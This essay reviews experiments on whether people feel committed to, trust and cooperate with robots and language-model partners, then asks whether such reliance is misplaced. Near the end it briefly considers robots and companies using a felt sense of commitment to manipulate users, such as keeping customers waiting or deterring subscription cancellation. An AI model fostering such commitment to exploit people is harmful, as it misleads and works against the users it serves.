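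Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello had four-year-olds play a version of the stag hunt with stickers as prizes. The big prize took two players, and the children were far more likely to try for it if they had made eye contact with the other player. Adults working together make their movements less efficient so that a partner can predict them more easily. A robot could do the same without a human body.

The remaining two factors are close coordination and mutual support. Two people who clear a pile of sand by passing buckets along a chain depend on each other at every step, and observers expect them to keep going longer than two people who work side by side. Mutual support means adjusting one's part when the partner needs help, as Rackham did for slow visitors.

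### Does a robot's effort make people persist?

Powell and Michael argue in *Feeling committed to a robot* that the sense of commitment explains behavior that trust does not. Someone's trust in her partner can explain why she expects the partner to keep going, but not why she keeps going herself when she gets bored.

Székely, Powell and colleagues, in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, tested whether people would keep at a dull task longer if their robot partner seemed to be working hard. Twenty-six participants played the snake game, moving a snake left and right to collect apples while a partner moved it up and down. The partner was a simple algorithm, but the experimenters told participants it was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of it practising.

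Before each of the 20 rounds, iCub supposedly had to decipher a captcha. Easy captchas had 3 characters and took 4 to 8 seconds, while hard ones had 12 and took 16 to 20. During each round, apples appeared more and more slowly. Participants earned nothing for collecting them and could end the round at any time.

Participants played for 83.5 seconds on average after a hard captcha and 74.0 seconds after an easy one, a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.54). They gave up sooner in the second half of the experiment, but still played longer after hard captchas.

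A hard captcha also made participants wait longer, and someone who has waited 20 seconds may simply want more out of the round. Székely and Michael had earlier run the same game with participants who knew that their partner was an algorithm, and the partner's apparent effort had no significant effect. This suggests that the wait alone doesn't explain the result, though a significant effect in one small experiment and none in another is weak evidence that the two differ. The time people spent playing also doesn't show whether they kept playing *because* they thought iCub expected it, as the definition requires.

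In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues studied a real interaction in which people and an iCub robot taught each other new skills. People put more effort into teaching the robot when it had made an effort to adapt to them.

### Do people believe a robot's promise?

The snake game involved no promises, but in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) had 162 students play a game in which a promise could matter. The student could end the game at once, giving both players €5, or trust the other player. The other player could then take €14 and leave the student nothing, or take €10 and roll a die, which paid the student €12 unless it came up 1. A roll paid the student €10 on average, so the student gained on average by trusting if the other player was more likely than not to roll.

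The other player was either a lifelike female android called FACE, a box with lights that used the same recorded voice, or the actress who had made the recordings. This player opened with an empty message, such as "Good luck!", or a promise to roll.

| Other player | Students who trusted after an empty message | Students who trusted after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 76% | 84% |
| Computer box | 74% | 79% |
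| Actress | 54% | 68% |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The students did not trust the actress more than the machines, but their reactions to her are poor evidence of how people treat a human promise, because she had to wear the android's hair and clothes and keep her face blank.

Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a promise increases trust in the android among people who see it as very like a human. In that group, 11 of the 13 students who heard an empty message trusted the android, as did all 10 who heard a promise, so the difference is due to the two students who didn't trust it. The students rated how human the android was after the game, so having trusted it may have affected their ratings. The increase was larger with the actress, whom 8 of 15 students trusted after an empty message and 12 of 14 after a promise. The idea is plausible, but testing it requires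 a much larger experiment.

People may trust a promise less when an AI wrote it, even if a human makes it. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran a similar game online with 1,082 people and let some of them choose ready-made promises written by ChatGPT. Players with this option were more likely to make a promise, but the other players believed those promises less, so overall trust was about the same as when people wrote their own messages. Listeners probably learn less from a promise when anybody can produce one with a click.

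### Chatbots that give their word

A robot that says one line and then acts gives people little basis for judging what it will do. People can discuss terms with a chatbot, and this seems to make a large difference. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned none. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

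Participants who could not chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less, but the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

The model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten whether or not there had been a chat, so its promises made little difference to its opening move. People seem to have learned from the chat that the model was already likely to cooperate, and to have done better because they knew. Heitzig and Potham expect the same benefit from a robot that announces its plan.

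Anwar and Georgalos also estimate that 40% of the people who chatted with the model before every round cooperated unconditionally, against 15% of those who chatted with a human. Those who chatted with a human more often answered a defection with a defection. These estimates are uncertain because players rarely defected, which left little data on how their partners would respond. If they are right, people held human partners to account more than they did the model.

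This high rate of cooperation is unusual. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a large online experiment that trust and cooperation fell when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether it was. Many other experiments have found such a "machine penalty", and conversation may remove it.

### Trusting machines and cheating them

People in the repeated game had a selfish reason to cooperate, because the model retaliated against defectors for longer than humans did. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) removed this reason by giving each of its 1,152 participants a new partner in every round. Partners exchanged messages, often agreed to cooperate, and then chose in private whether to do so. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. The machines were language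 models with one of three characters: cooperative, selfish, or "fair", which meant balancing their own interests against the common interest but giving slightly more weight to their own.

| Partner | How often the partner broke an agreement | How often people broke an agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% |

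The cooperative agents never broke their word, and people cheated them about two-thirds of the time. Yet participants rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy than humans. These ratings were justified, given how often the humans cheated each other.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes more generally that responding to a partner's actions is different from feeling obliged to reciprocate. Karpus and colleagues, whom Anwar and Georgalos cite, had already found that people expect an AI to be as cooperative as a human but feel less guilt about exploiting it. So people readily feel that a machine is committed to them, but much less readily feel committed to the machine. This is a problem for the robot nurse that is supposed to get patients to take their pills. The participants may not be morally at fault, though, since a language model has no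 use for its winnings and it isn't obvious that cheating it wrongs anybody.

### What people believe about robots' freedom

Michael and Salice hope to avoid the question of free will, but their users may have views on it. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, asked 32 children aged five to seven to predict what a toy robot called Robovie or a boy called Billy would do. Each child watched videos of only one of them. A narrator explained that Robovie was programmed to know about science and that Billy's parents were scientists, and that each of them always played the science game. The children then chose between that and a history game in three situations:

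| Situation | Prediction for Billy | Prediction for Robovie |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stands in the way | Science game | Science game |
| The science game is broken | History game | History game |
| Playing the science game would hurt another child's feelings | History game | Evenly split |

The children were therefore confident that a programmed robot would change its habits because of a broken toy, but doubted that it would do so because of somebody's feelings. Their doubt resembles the intuition behind the objection that robots can't commit, since a promise also gives an agent a reason that comes from another person.

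Flanagan and colleagues also asked children whether Robovie or Billy "chose to" or "had to" play the game, and found no difference between the robot and the human. They take this as a sign that children see robots and humans as similarly free. But when the game wasn't broken, the answers were close to fifty-fifty for both, so the children may have been unsure about both. And 32 children are too few to rule out a modest difference.

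Whether people believe a robot is conscious also affects whether they think it has free will. Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall investigated this in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, a chapter in a book edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. According to a summary of Nahmias's findings in Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), people are more inclined to say that robots have free will if they are told that the robots are conscious, and they give most weight to conscious emotions. Yet emotion plays no part in most philosophical theories of free will. The findings fit the suspicion that Searle's robots are missing consciousness, not the gap, but they are evidence about what people think, and people could be wrong.

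People don't seem to need a robot to have emotions in order to rely on it. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues thought the fair agents had about as much capacity as humans to act and take responsibility, but less capacity to feel, and still rated them as more trustworthy.

Beliefs about how a machine works can change people's automatic responses to it. Stenzel and colleagues, whose work Székely and colleagues discuss, told some people that their robot partner worked in a human-like way and others that it worked deterministically. Only the first group automatically kept track of the robot's part of the task as they would with a human partner. If a sense of commitment depends on similar processes, telling users that a robot is "just following its program" might weaken that sense. Engineers could not then completely ignore the question of free will, because users' answers to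 it would affect whether the robot worked as intended.

### Is the reliance misplaced?

The reply serves Michael and Salice's purpose. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people relied on GPT-5.2 and usually earned 30 points a round instead of 17, and nobody had to decide whether it could have done otherwise. Michael and Salice themselves say the reply doesn't show that robots make commitments. A critic can accept all these results and object that people also get angry with their phones, which make no commitments.

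The critic can also object to this reply. If robots can't commit, then engineers who make people feel that they do are encouraging people to rely on commitments that don't exist. Powell and Michael describe an experiment in which people followed a robot during a fire evacuation although they had just seen it navigate badly. In another, people were more willing to throw books into a rubbish bin at a robot's request when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. They worry that in military or rescue work, a sense of commitment to a robot could lead people to endanger themselves or others.

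Relying on a robot is a mistake only if the robot is likely to let people down. If the hospital robot brings the linen whenever it says it will, the nurse can reasonably count on it, whether or not she thinks it has free will. Engineers can build robots that dependable, at least for simple tasks.

For this answer to work, though, people must rely on the robot because it is dependable. Some of Michael and Salice's six factors are better evidence of dependability than others. An accurate reputation, a habit of helping when a partner falls behind, and a guilt-like state that really affects what the robot does are all evidence that it will do its part. But engineers can give an unreliable robot large, friendly eyes as easily as a reliable one. And participants in the snake game persisted because of effort that nobody had made, since there were no captchas. A company could use the same trick to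 keep customers waiting.

The answer also doesn't cover many of the cases in which Powell and Michael most want people to feel committed. They imagine a shop robot that is helping a customer, Jack, but looking for a sweater in the wrong place. Jack can see where the sweaters are and is tempted to go to another shop. If he felt committed to the robot, he might stay. This would benefit the shop, but the robot is not being dependable, and it is hard to see what Jack would gain by waiting.

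People can rely too much on even a very dependable machine. In another of Powell and Michael's examples, Claire's cruise control works so well on a long motorway drive that she starts to daydream, and she may not react if a child walks into the road. They hope that a sense of commitment to the shared task would keep her alert. That might help, but the problem in this case is too much trust, so engineers can't measure success simply by how much people trust the machine. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) likewise argues that maximising trust in language models encourages overreliance, and that people need a level of trust that matches what the model can do.

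When a patient takes her pills because she feels committed to her robot nurse, the robot's dependability matters less. She is motivated more by what it seems to expect of her than by reliance on it. If the pills are good for her and she welcomes the encouragement, there is little to object to. But the same feeling could make her reluctant to cancel her subscription to the robot, and its manufacturer would have an obvious interest in encouraging that reluctance.
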